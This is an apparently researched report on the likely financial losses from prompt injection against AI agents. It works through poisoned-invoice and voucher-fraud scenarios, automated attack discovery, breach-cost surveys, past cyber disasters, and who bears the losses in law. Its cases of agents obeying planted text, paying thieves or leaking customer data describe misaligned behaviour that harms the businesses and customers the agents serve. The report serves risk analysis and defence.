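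The study also provides evidence that errors can be correlated across models. Fake headlines that Wang and Saxena placed in a normal news feed changed the decisions of four models from three developers in 46% to 72% of trials. Having several agents debate the news barely helped, because they persuaded one another that the fake headlines were true. When three analysts instead reported separately to an agent that combined their views, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%.

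### Many small attacks

A diffuse wave of attacks raises *p*, the chance that any given agent is compromised, without needing a worm or shared flaw. The correlation between victims may be close to zero. If *p* rose from 1% to 3% in the example of 100,000 agents, the average annual loss would triple to $3 million, with a standard deviation of only $54,000. This small spread would make the total loss predictable, though the losses would still be hard to stop.

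Such a wave could consist partly of ordinary customers. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested direct prompt injections meant to manipulate customer-service agents for profit. The attempts succeeded about 56% of the time against simulated airline support and 28% against a hotel front desk, but only 2% to 6% against a healthcare portal and two other services. Each loss might be too small to justify legal action, but if 1,000 people a week tried to obtain an undeserved $50 voucher from an airline at that 56% success rate, and the airline honored the vouchers, it would lose nearly $1.5 million a year.

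Losses from a single flaw stop once the developer fixes it, but when losses come from many separate attacks, fixing one product or blocking one injected text leaves the other attacks running. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated attackers to keep searching for new exploits in its browser agent, so that it can patch them before criminals use them. This search has no natural end, and it protects only OpenAI's customers.

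A wave of separate attacks may also fail to trigger a coordinated response. A worm gets a name, press coverage and an emergency update. But if 15 firms each lose $5,000 to different attackers, each firm calls its own bank, and possibly nobody connects the cases. The police in any one town might see only one report of invoice fraud.

As cases increase, the people who handle them can fall behind. Nagaraj and Lee assume in their model that human review becomes saturated under stress, but they do not measure this. In queueing theory, delays rise sharply as a team nears its capacity. Suppose a bank's fraud team can close 100 cases a week. In the simplest model with random arrivals, the average time from report to resolution is less than a day if 90 new cases arrive each week, and a full week if 99 arrive. At 110, the backlog grows without limit. Banks are more likely to recover a payment in the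 first few hours, so a 10% increase in attacks could raise losses by much more than 10%.

A wave of attacks can also make later attacks less effective. Firms that lose money tighten their approval rules, and filters learn to detect commonly used attack wording. The easiest targets may have switched their agents off before later attackers reach them.

### Why the losses may not arrive

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although nearly all of them have some weakness that an attacker could exploit. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by the economics of mass attacks. Someone who attacks a million people has to earn more per person, on average, than the attack costs, so a few easy and lucrative victims aren't enough. In their example, a few bank accounts open to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog, but learning a million dogs'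 names would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

Research costs could also make the poisoned-invoice attack unprofitable. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies brought in $75,000, but each had to name the victim's real supplier. If finding that name cost $10 per firm, the attacker would spend $100,000 and lose money. Turning stolen transfers into usable cash is also expensive. If the attacker kept only half the takings, they would break even at $3.75 of research per firm. That limit would fall to about 19 cents if agents obeyed the injected instructions 0.1% of the time instead of 2%.

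Anthropic judged in March 2026 that most criminals could still earn more from phishing or ransomware than from prompt injection. But they may be able to combine phishing with prompt injection, since one fraudulent email can contain a visible message for a person and a hidden one for an agent. Adding the hidden message to an existing phishing campaign takes almost no extra money or effort, though it might make the email easier for filters to catch.

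Attackers also risk detection. David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that they will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls in a system's logs could reveal them early.

The economic argument fits the evidence so far, which includes many demonstrations but few confirmed thefts. But it applies only to attackers who want money. A vandal or a hostile government could release a destructive worm without seeking profit, and the loss could exceed that from years of petty theft.

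### Falling costs and the SQL injection precedent

By the same arithmetic, defenders are worse off when attacks become cheaper. If an AI agent could research each supplier for $1, preparing the 10,000 invoices would cost $10,000, and the attacker would still make a profit of $27,500 after losing half the takings.

Finding a working injection is already cheap. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to discover attack strategies for about $135, made up of $20 in fees and roughly $115 worth of model use that a flat-rate subscription covered. Older methods based on reinforcement learning can cost more than $100, and their strategies often transfer poorly to other models, so an attacker may have to pay that again for each new target. Spread over 10,000 emails, $135 is little more than a cent per message.

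Defenders also benefit when attacks are easy to search for. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses and train its models against them before release. This gives developers a head start on criminals, who don't yet have access to the model, but it helps only firms that use the hardened models.

In December 2025, David C warned that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of their owners had dealt with the risk. If developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection, he wrote, "a similar wave of breaches may follow."

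The warning is conditional and includes no estimate of the damage. SQL injection is a better precedent for the timing of losses than for their size. It shows that a known weakness can cause modest losses for a decade and then large ones once enough systems depend on it. Prompt injection got its name only in 2022, so small losses in the first few years are compatible with both the warning and the economic argument. The two may differ most in how their losses decline. SQL injection became rare after programmers adopted a reliable fix and safer defaults, but David C expects that prompt injection may never have such a fix. Any decline would then have to come from limits on what agents can do.

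## What data breaches and past widespread cyberattacks have cost

Few losses from prompt injection have a known cost, so people who need a figure usually take one from ordinary data breaches or past cyber disasters. The most quoted figure for the cost of a breach comes from an annual survey conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and sponsored and analysed by IBM. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and the average cost was $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives a higher average, $5.89 million, for breaches that involved prompt injection.

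### How IBM builds up the cost

Ponemon's researchers interviewed more than 3,550 security staff and executives for the 2026 edition, according to Claims Journal (2026). IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains that the researchers divide the aftermath of a breach into activities and ask people who know the case what each one cost. The interviewees mark their estimates on a number line instead of providing accounting records, and they estimate indirect costs separately.

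The activities fall into four groups:

- detection and escalation, such as forensic work and crisis management
- notification of customers and regulators
- post-breach response, such as help desks, credit monitoring, legal fees and fines
- lost business, including downtime, departing customers and a damaged reputation

Detection, escalation and lost business made up about $3.18 million of the $4.99 million in 2026, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Lost business is the least certain part, because it includes an extrapolated value for customers who left or never came. A firm that loses 50 customers worth $2,000 a year each could report a loss of $100,000 if it counts one year of their business, or $500,000 if it counts five years.

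The list of activities doesn't include stolen money, and the survey covers only breaches that put confidential records at risk. The breaches in the 2025 edition ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records. The survey could therefore include an agent's leak of a customer database, but not the joinery's $5,000 payment to a false supplier. Pricing every successful injection at $5.89 million would overstate that theft more than a thousandfold.

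SecureWorld also reports that breaches contained within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, against $5.65 million for slower ones, and attributes almost all of the difference to speed. Part of the difference is probably because large, complicated breaches cost more and take longer to contain. Slow discovery is still a concern with agents, because a compromised agent may finish its task and report success.

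### How many cases lie behind the $5.89 million

AI-related breaches made up 21% of the breaches in IBM's 2026 report, or about 126 organisations, up from 13% a year earlier, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's public summaries do not give the number of these organisations that reported prompt injection. In the 2025 edition, 17% of organisations with an AI-related breach reported it, or about 13 cases. The same share in 2026 would be about 21 cases.

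The average cost of 21 breaches depends heavily on which organisations are included. US breaches cost $11.5 million on average in 2026, and US organisations made up 11% of the 2025 sample. If that share held in 2026, breaches elsewhere cost about $4.2 million on average, and a typical group of 21 would include two or three US organisations. A group with five would average $5.9 million, even if prompt injection added nothing to the cost of a breach.

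IBM gives no margin of error for any of its averages, and says in its 2025 report that it can't calculate one because the sampling wasn't scientific. Interviewees could also name more than one type of AI incident, so the full cost of a breach that began with a compromised plug-in and also involved prompt injection could be counted under both types.

The higher cost of AI-related breaches is also new. In 2025, breaches through an attack on an AI model or application averaged $4.46 million, almost exactly the average for all breaches that year. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) reports an average of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI in 2026 and $4.70 million for the others. Those figures can produce the overall average of $4.99 million only if nearly half of all breaches involved AI, which is far more than 21%. The AI group probably also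 includes incidents involving "shadow AI", tools that employees use without approval, which Baker Donelson puts at 43% of incidents. The gap between the two averages is therefore weak evidence of what prompt injection costs.

IBM says the cost is higher because attacks on a model's behavior extend the repair work "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). This is plausible, since a firm can replace a stolen password in a minute but may need weeks to decide whether to restore the permissions of an agent that followed an attacker's instructions. IBM's summaries don't split the $5.89 million by activity, so outsiders can't check whether the money went to that work.

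The $5.89 million figure is best read as a sign that a breach involving prompt injection can cost about as much as any other breach of similar size. It doesn't measure how often such breaches happen, because every organisation in the survey had already had a breach. The category also covers any AI model or application, so some cases may involve chatbots that could not take actions.

### Why an average misleads when a few losses are enormous

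Suppose that 100 firms suffer a breach. Ninety-nine lose $100,000 each and one loses $100 million, so the average loss is $1.1 million. A researcher who surveys 20 of these firms at random has a one-in-five chance of including the one with the huge loss. The survey average will be $5.1 million if that firm is included and $100,000 if it isn't, and neither is close to the true average.

IBM deals with this problem by leaving out very small and very large breaches. This makes its average steadier from year to year, but the average can't be used to estimate losses from minor incidents or rare, extreme ones. IBM also warns against multiplying its cost per record to estimate the cost of a breach of millions of records.

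Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) includes extreme losses and draws its data from public sources such as lawsuits, company filings and breach disclosures. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss per incident was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, more than 20 times the median. One incident in twenty cost more than $32 million.

Firm size affects the largest losses more than the typical ones. Among firms with less than $100 million in annual revenue, the median loss was $357,000 and the worst 5% of losses exceeded $9.1 million. Among those with more than $10 billion, the figures were $2.2 million and $266.2 million. The median was about six times higher for the largest firms, while the 95th percentile was 29 times higher. Small firms can still lose more relative to their size. Cyentia Institute finds that the top 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue.

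The kind of incident affects losses even more than the size of the firm does. By 2024 the median loss from accidental disclosure or misuse by insiders had fallen to $6,900, while the median for ransomware had risen to $3.2 million. An agent that sends a customer list to a stranger could cause a loss near either figure. The incident resembles a misdirected email if the stranger ignores the list, but is much more like ransomware if the stranger uses it to extort the firm.

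Even a median depends on the period. The same study puts the typical loss at almost $3 million on a trend line that ends in 2024, nearly five times the median for the whole decade. Cyentia Institute calls its figures conservative because public records often omit indirect costs. But small losses rarely lead to a lawsuit or appear in a company's accounts, which biases the figures upward.

Insurance claims include many of those smaller losses. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses the amounts that insurers paid or set aside for claims. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019*, the median was $110,000 in 2024, up from $61,000 in 2019. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 66 of 8,936 claims from firms with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million. IBM's average would therefore be among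 the most expensive 1% of these claims.

| Source | What it counts | Middle of the range | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2026 | 602 breaches, from interviews; very small and very large ones left out | Mean of $4.99 million | Not covered |
| Cyentia Institute, 2025 | Publicly recorded losses, 2015–2024 | Median of $603,000; mean of $14 million | 5% above $32 million |
| Verizon, 2026 | US cyber insurance claims | Median of $110,000 in 2024 | Not given |
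| NetDiligence, 2025 | Claims from firms with revenue below $2 billion, 2020–2024 | Not given | 0.7% at $5 million or more |

Claims are incomplete too, because they exclude losses the policy didn't cover and firms without cyber insurance. But for a firm like the joinery, a breach cost of around $100,000 is a much better starting point than $5 million.

### Florêncio and Herley on cybercrime surveys

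Survey averages are most misleading when someone multiplies them up to a national total. Florêncio and Herley explain the problem in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). Most people lose nothing to cybercrime in a given year, so nearly all of the estimated total comes from a handful of answers. In a survey of 1,000 people that represents 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so a single reported loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

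That respondent may have misremembered, exaggerated or typed an extra zero, and surveyors seldom check. Errors in an opinion poll tend to cancel out, but losses can't be negative, so no answer can offset an invented $50,000. Florêncio and Herley cite the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, in which two respondents gave answers that would have added $37 billion to the estimate, more than all the other respondents combined. The commission left them out, but a less careful surveyor might have kept them.

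IBM's survey avoids the worst of this problem because it draws on several interviews per organisation, excludes the extremes and does not estimate a national total. Readers can easily reintroduce the problem by extrapolating from its figures. Among breached organisations, 21% had an AI-related breach, and applying that share to all companies and multiplying by the $5.89 million average would give a total in the trillions. That total would be invalid because the 21% covers only organisations that had a breach, most of those AI-related breaches probably did not involve prompt injection, and the average comes from organisations far larger than a typical company.

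### The untraceable $2.3 billion

A figure circulating online puts worldwide losses from prompt injection in 2025 at $2.3 billion. Its supposed source is a "2025 AI Threat Intelligence Report" from Recorded Future, a company that sells information about cyber threats, but no report with that title and figure appears to exist.

Recorded Future's published reports don't fit the claim well. *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (March 2026) discusses prompt injection against agents at length but contains no estimate of losses. It refers to "the first agentic data breach" as a future event and predicts that prompt injection will likely become a mainstream technique for attacking businesses. The company would be unlikely to write that if it had just counted $2.3 billion in losses. The foreword to its *2026 State of Security* (2026) adds that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber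 operations," but that remark is mainly about attackers who use AI, so it is weaker evidence against the figure.

The claim's details are also doubtful. The claimed 340% increase to $2.3 billion implies losses of more than $500 million in 2024, when few agents could make payments. One article that repeats the claim attributes OpenClaw, the open-source agent, to a Beijing company that supposedly supplies it to 15,000 Chinese enterprises.

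The $2.3 billion figure should not be used, even as an upper limit or as one of several figures in a range. Without an original source, nobody can tell whether it includes jailbreaks, ordinary fraud against chatbots or losses that victims later recovered, or correct it if it does. It still circulates partly because its size is plausible, though that is not evidence that it is right. About 390 breaches at IBM's average of $5.89 million each would produce it, and 390 breaches worldwide is not an absurd number.

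Figures with a real source can also be misreported. IBM found that breaches in which the attackers used AI cost an average of $6 million. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* presents this as the average for all breaches. A reader can find this mistake within minutes by checking IBM's original figure.

### NotPetya

Unlike surveys of single breaches, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* covers incidents in which one cause hits many organisations at once. It gives a median loss of $90 million for the 50 largest on record, so the figure describes disasters rather than such incidents in general. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of the 50, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses (Cyentia Institute, 2021). An AI agent with access to several firms' data is trusted in the same way as those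 insiders and third parties.

NotPetya is the best-known example. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. The software spread through the internal networks of multinational companies that did business in Ukraine and permanently scrambled the data on their computers.

The usual estimate of the total worldwide damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in Wired. The White House never published the calculation. Greenberg also listed the losses of six companies, including $870 million at the drugmaker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The six companies' losses add up to less than a quarter of the $10 billion,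 and the rest is hard to check.

Two features of NotPetya also apply to attacks on agents. The attackers got in through an update that customers had good reason to trust, and the person who altered the Cline package used the same approach. Recovery was also slow and expensive. Maersk needed ten days of emergency work to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

NotPetya is a less useful guide to how damage from prompt injection would spread. It was ordinary code that ran the same way on every machine it could reach, whereas a model may refuse a planted instruction. Most firms could also switch off a compromised agent and have staff do its work, which Maersk could not do because its staff had no computers to work on. A firm would lose that option if its agents could delete servers and backups, or if it no longer had people who knew how to do the work.

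### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. Flights, hospital appointments and bank services stopped in many countries because so many organisations ran the same product, which had deep access to their machines.

Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It identified which companies depended on the affected systems and modelled their direct financial losses. About a quarter of the companies were disrupted, losing roughly $43 million each on average. The total excludes smaller firms and the rest of the world, so comparing it with NotPetya's $10 billion doesn't show which event was worse. Parametrix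 expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss.

The CrowdStrike outage is the closest precedent for a common-cause attack on agents, because models and agent products also reach their customers through updates from one supplier. The outage shows that recovery can take much longer than fixing the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some companies needed days to recover.

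Repairs could be faster for agents that run on a developer's servers, because the developer can restore an earlier model or block a known attack text for every customer without anyone working on individual machines. That would stop further losses, but it would not recover money the agents had already paid out or recall emails they had already sent. The CrowdStrike fault, by contrast, involved no theft, and most of its cost was lost working time.

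The share of customers harmed would also differ. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed nearly every running Windows machine that received it, but a weakness in a model causes losses only where an attacker gets text to an agent that obeys it. If a flaw exposed 100,000 firms, and attackers reached 10% of them and succeeded against half of those, 5,000 firms would be compromised. Estimates of an injection attack's cost therefore shouldn't assume that every customer of a popular agent has a CrowdStrike-sized loss.

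### Jaguar Land Rover and the UK event scale

Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Its factories stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body supported by the insurance industry, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a likely range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion.

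The Centre first estimated how many cars Jaguar Land Rover failed to build, and put the lost profit and continuing fixed expenses at about £108 million a week. It then modelled the effect on suppliers and dealers, and concluded that the attack affected around 5,000 British organisations. More than half of the total loss fell on the company. If the other organisations, which were not attacked themselves, bore £900 million between them, they lost an average of £180,000 each.

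The estimate dates from October 2025 and assumes that production would return to normal by January 2026. Some costs arrive later. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes what is evidently the same attack and says the carmaker now faces many class-action lawsuits.

Since February 2025, the Centre has rated such events from one to five, based on their total cost to the UK and the share of British organisations affected. It considers an event if it affects several organisations and could cost more than £100 million. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover was a category 3. The attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op in spring 2025 were together a category 2, at a cost of £270 million to £440 million.

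The Centre treated the attacks on the two retailers as a single event because they came close together and apparently from the same group. Scattered prompt injections would be hard to rate in this way. If 40,000 British firms each lost £5,000 to unconnected attackers over a year, the total would be £200 million, twice the threshold, but the losses would not form a single event that the Centre could rate.

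Jaguar Land Rover's case shows how an interruption at one company spreads to others. A small supplier can run out of cash while it waits for its customer's systems to return. An interruption would spread the same way from any firm whose agents handle orders or payments for a long chain of suppliers. The size of Jaguar Land Rover's loss is a poor guide for most firms, though. A car factory can't build cars by hand when its systems are down, whereas the joinery could go back to reading its own invoices the same afternoon. Few manufacturers have given language-model agents control of anything that could stop a production line.

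### The Lloyd's payments scenario

The largest figure in this field is an estimate for a hypothetical cyberattack that disrupts a major payments system. In October 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that such an attack would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

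The $3.5 trillion is lost output, which the researchers calculated by modelling how much the world would produce over five years with and without the attack. It includes lost sales and postponed investment, so it is a much broader measure than stolen money, repair bills or insurance claims. Spread evenly, it comes to $700 billion a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $105 trillion that the world produced in 2023. Comparing the full $3.5 trillion with a one-year estimate of injection losses would make the ratio between them five times too large, even if both figures counted the same kinds of loss.

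The scenario is useful for thinking about agents mainly because it follows a disruption beyond its first victims. Companies that can't pay their suppliers cause trouble for businesses the attack didn't hit directly, and some of the damage lasts long after the system is running again. The attack has little in common with prompt injection. Lloyd's assumes that attackers disable shared infrastructure, while a compromised agent only uses it. Thousands of agents could pay false invoices without disrupting the payments system, and the thefts would depend on that system working.

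A large wave of such thefts could still lead banks to block payments initiated by agents until the banks understood the problem. Firms that relied on agents would then have to pay their bills by hand, and the delay could cost them more than the thefts. The cost of the delay would depend on how many payments agents were making by then and how quickly people could take over, and the Lloyd's model includes neither factor.

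## Who pays: users, developers, businesses and insurers

When an agent pays $5,000 to a thief, the account holder, a bank, a merchant or an insurer may bear the loss. For a private customer in the United States, who bears it depends mainly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised, which is still unsettled for AI agents. Businesses usually have less protection, and people who pay in cryptocurrency usually have none.

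### Was the payment authorised?

Suppose the assistant works not for the joinery but for a private person, who has given it their bank login to pay household bills. A poisoned invoice makes it send $5,000 to a stranger. In the United States, Regulation E determines whether the bank has to refund the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible, explains the regulation in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*.

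A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer gained nothing from it. But customers who give someone else their "access device" are responsible for that person's transfers until they tell the bank to stop accepting them, unless the person got the device by fraud or robbery. The CFPB's definition of an access device includes codes as well as cards, so a saved login would probably qualify.

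Lawyers could apply these rules to the $5,000 in at least three ways. If the agent is only a tool, like a banking app, the customer initiated the transfer and the bank owes nothing. If the agent counts as a person the customer gave the access device to, the exception applies and the customer again bears the loss. But if the attacker initiated the transfer by taking control of the agent, the bank must refund it.

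In one of the CFPB's examples, a fraudster hacks into someone's phone and sends money from its mobile wallet. The CFPB considers the transfer unauthorised even though the owner set up the wallet. This supports the customer, because taking over an agent with planted text looks similar. A bank could reply that nobody broke into anything, since the attacker only sent an email and the agent used the login as its owner had arranged.

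The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, describes liability for a compromised agent as unresolved and warns that customers could bear the loss. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

Customers bear a small share of the loss if the transfer counts as unauthorised. The federal rule *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR) limits a customer's loss to $50 if they notify the bank within two business days of learning that an access device was lost or stolen, and to $500 if they take longer. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. Carelessness doesn't raise the limits, so a bank could not make customers pay more for giving an agent too much freedom.

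Long delays in reporting can cost customers much more. Customers have 60 days from the date of a statement to report an unauthorised transfer that appears on it. After that, they can lose the full amount of any later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. Suppose an agent sends a thief $5,000 every month from March to July, and the first payment appears on a statement dated March 31. A customer who doesn't notice until August could lose the June and July payments, which total $10,000. An agent that files each payment as settled makes such a delay more likely.

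Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a US law firm, points out that Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers, and that banks may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes. It would be hard to argue that the $5,000 transfer was "incorrect", because the bank carried out exactly the instruction it received.

### Banks' new terms for agents

Some banks are trying to settle who pays by contract. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced terms for third-party AI tools that took effect on November 24, 2026. Transactions that an agent submits are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* go further by allowing agents only through connection methods the bank has approved, and it has not approved any. In October,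 *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that other major US banks were restricting agents' access to accounts.

A clause like Wells Fargo's might well fail against a private customer. Customers cannot sign away their rights under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, and the CFPB considers any contract that tries to restrict those rights a violation. But the CFPB accepts that customers can give a third party actual authority to make payments for them. Wells Fargo could argue that its clause merely records such authority. A customer could answer that authority to pay an electricity bill does not extend to paying a thief.

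Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial-services lawyers expect litigation. California is already examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses from AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The outcome could affect later losses, because a bank that has to refund payments caused by prompt injection has a stronger reason to detect them than one that can pass the losses on to customers.

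### Cards, British accounts and cryptocurrency

For US credit cards, Regulation Z limits the cardholder's share of an unauthorised purchase to $50. But its test of authority is broader than Regulation E's, because a purchase also counts as authorised if the buyer had "implied" or "apparent" authority. Apparent authority exists when a cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for them. An agent that has its owner's card details could easily seem to have such authority.

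The card networks' rules may protect customers more than the law does. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that American Express, Discover, Mastercard and Visa all promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions. Their rules also cover goods that never arrive. A customer whose agent bought $5,000 of goods from a fake shop could therefore dispute the charge without proving that the agent lacked authority. The shop would then owe the money, and if it had disappeared, the bank that processed its card payments would usually bear the loss.

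Proving what the customer authorised is a practical problem as well as a legal one. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to solve this by keeping digitally signed records of the customer's instructions. A signed limit of $500 would be strong evidence that the customer didn't authorise a $5,000 payment, but a signed instruction to "pay any invoice that matches an order" could help the bank argue that they did.

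In Britain the question of authorisation matters less, because private customers can often get a refund either way. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require banks to refund unauthorised payments, usually minus no more than £35. If a fraudster deceives a customer into making a bank transfer within the UK, rules introduced in October 2024 require reimbursement of up to £85,000, minus an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Businesses qualify only if they have fewer than ten employees and a low turnover, so the joinery, with twelve, would be too large.

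A payment caused by prompt injection could still be covered by neither set of British rules. A bank might argue that the payment was authorised because the agent used valid credentials, and that nobody deceived the customer, who never saw the invoice. The British Treasury has opened a consultation on agentic payments, according to Chargeflow.

Cryptocurrency offers no comparable route to a refund. No bank can reverse the transfer, and the Consumer Bankers Association warns that federal protections may not apply to some or all cryptocurrency transactions. It also says new payment systems for agents, such as x402, may lack the protections of card networks. An agent might choose such a system for its lower fees, and its owner could lose the right to a refund without having made that choice. Attackers can also steer agents toward cryptocurrency, as the fake Python documentation site did by offering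 it as a way to pay. The Grok thief returned most of the money after negotiation, but no payment rule required it.

The table shows who would probably bear the $5,000 if nobody recovers it from the thief.

| Source of the payment | If it counts as unauthorised | If it counts as authorised |
|---|---|---|
| US personal bank account | The bank, except for $50 or $500 if the customer reports it in time | The customer |
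| US credit card | The card issuer or the merchant's side | The cardholder, unless a dispute over missing goods succeeds |
| UK personal bank account | The bank, except for up to £35 | The two banks, except for up to £100, if the fraud counts as deceiving the customer |
| US business bank account | Usually the firm, if the bank followed agreed security checks | The firm |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | The wallet's owner | The wallet's owner |

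### The joinery's position

Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't protect the joinery. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs business transfers in the United States. It generally leaves the loss with the firm if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that they had agreed on. The assistant's valid login would pass most such procedures. A firm can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the fraud did not come through its own staff or systems, but this fraud came through the joinery's own assistant.

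The supplier's name on the payment would not help much either, because under Article 4A the receiving bank can usually rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

The joinery still owes the real supplier for the timber. If the fraudulent invoice came from the supplier's hijacked mailbox, the joinery might be able to share the loss, because some US courts have placed such losses on whichever business could more easily have prevented the fraud.

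### Leaked data and claims by customers

If the assistant also forwards customers' letters to the attacker, the legal costs could soon exceed the $5,000. A British firm would have to report the leak to the data-protection regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, the firm would also have to tell the customers. They could claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The most serious violations carry fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Every US state has its own law on notifying people of certain data breaches.

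A leak does not automatically make the firm liable, because British law requires appropriate rather than perfect security. But the joinery would find it hard to explain why an assistant that pays invoices had access to every customer's correspondence.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that responsibility is difficult to assign because the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, while the firm using it knows the task but perhaps not the weaknesses. The paper proposes keeping primary responsibility with the firm using the model, while also taking account of what each supplier knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, funded the research.

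Reed and colleagues add that people's legal responsibility for their tools depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. They worry that this test will work poorly for agents whose actions nobody can predict. Prompt injection is an easier case than most, because it has been publicly known in general form since 2022. A firm could foresee that a stranger's email might cause its agent to make a payment, even if it might not foresee the exact payment.

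An injected agent can also make contracts. The United Nations' model law on automated contracting makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If planted text made the joinery's assistant order $5,000 worth of oak from an honest merchant, the joinery would probably have to pay for it. If the seller had planted the text, it could not enforce the contract. The model law has no legal force until a country adopts it, but courts have reached similar results without it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The case did not involve prompt injection, but the tribunal did not let the airline avoid liability by blaming its software.

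### What the developer owes

The joinery could try to recover its losses from the company that sold it the assistant. Standard contracts for business software commonly limit the supplier's total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and they often exclude lost profits. A firm that pays $100 a month could then recover at most $1,200, even if a court found the product at fault. The joinery is probably too small to negotiate better terms, though large customers can.

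The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some victims a claim that no contract can remove. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on the supplier's servers. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the developer was careless. A hacker or other third party contributing to the damage does not reduce the developer's liability.

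Few losses from prompt injection would qualify for compensation under the directive. Only private individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property, or the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. A business could not claim even for deleted files. If an injected assistant deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, unless a backup let them restore the photographs for free. Stolen money would not qualify because the directive does not cover purely financial losses, and it leaves leaks of personal data to data-protection law. Free, open-source agents that nobody supplies commercially are exempt.

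Even the family with the lost photographs would have to show that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The developer could argue that no agent fully resists prompt injection and that users know this. The family could reply that a developer who knows this should not sell an assistant that deletes files without asking. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

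### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Whoever bears the loss may have insurance, but most policies were written before AI agents became common. If a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk by name, the insurer may still have to pay for it, which is known as silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that silent cover accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if customers replaced silent cover with policies that name AI.

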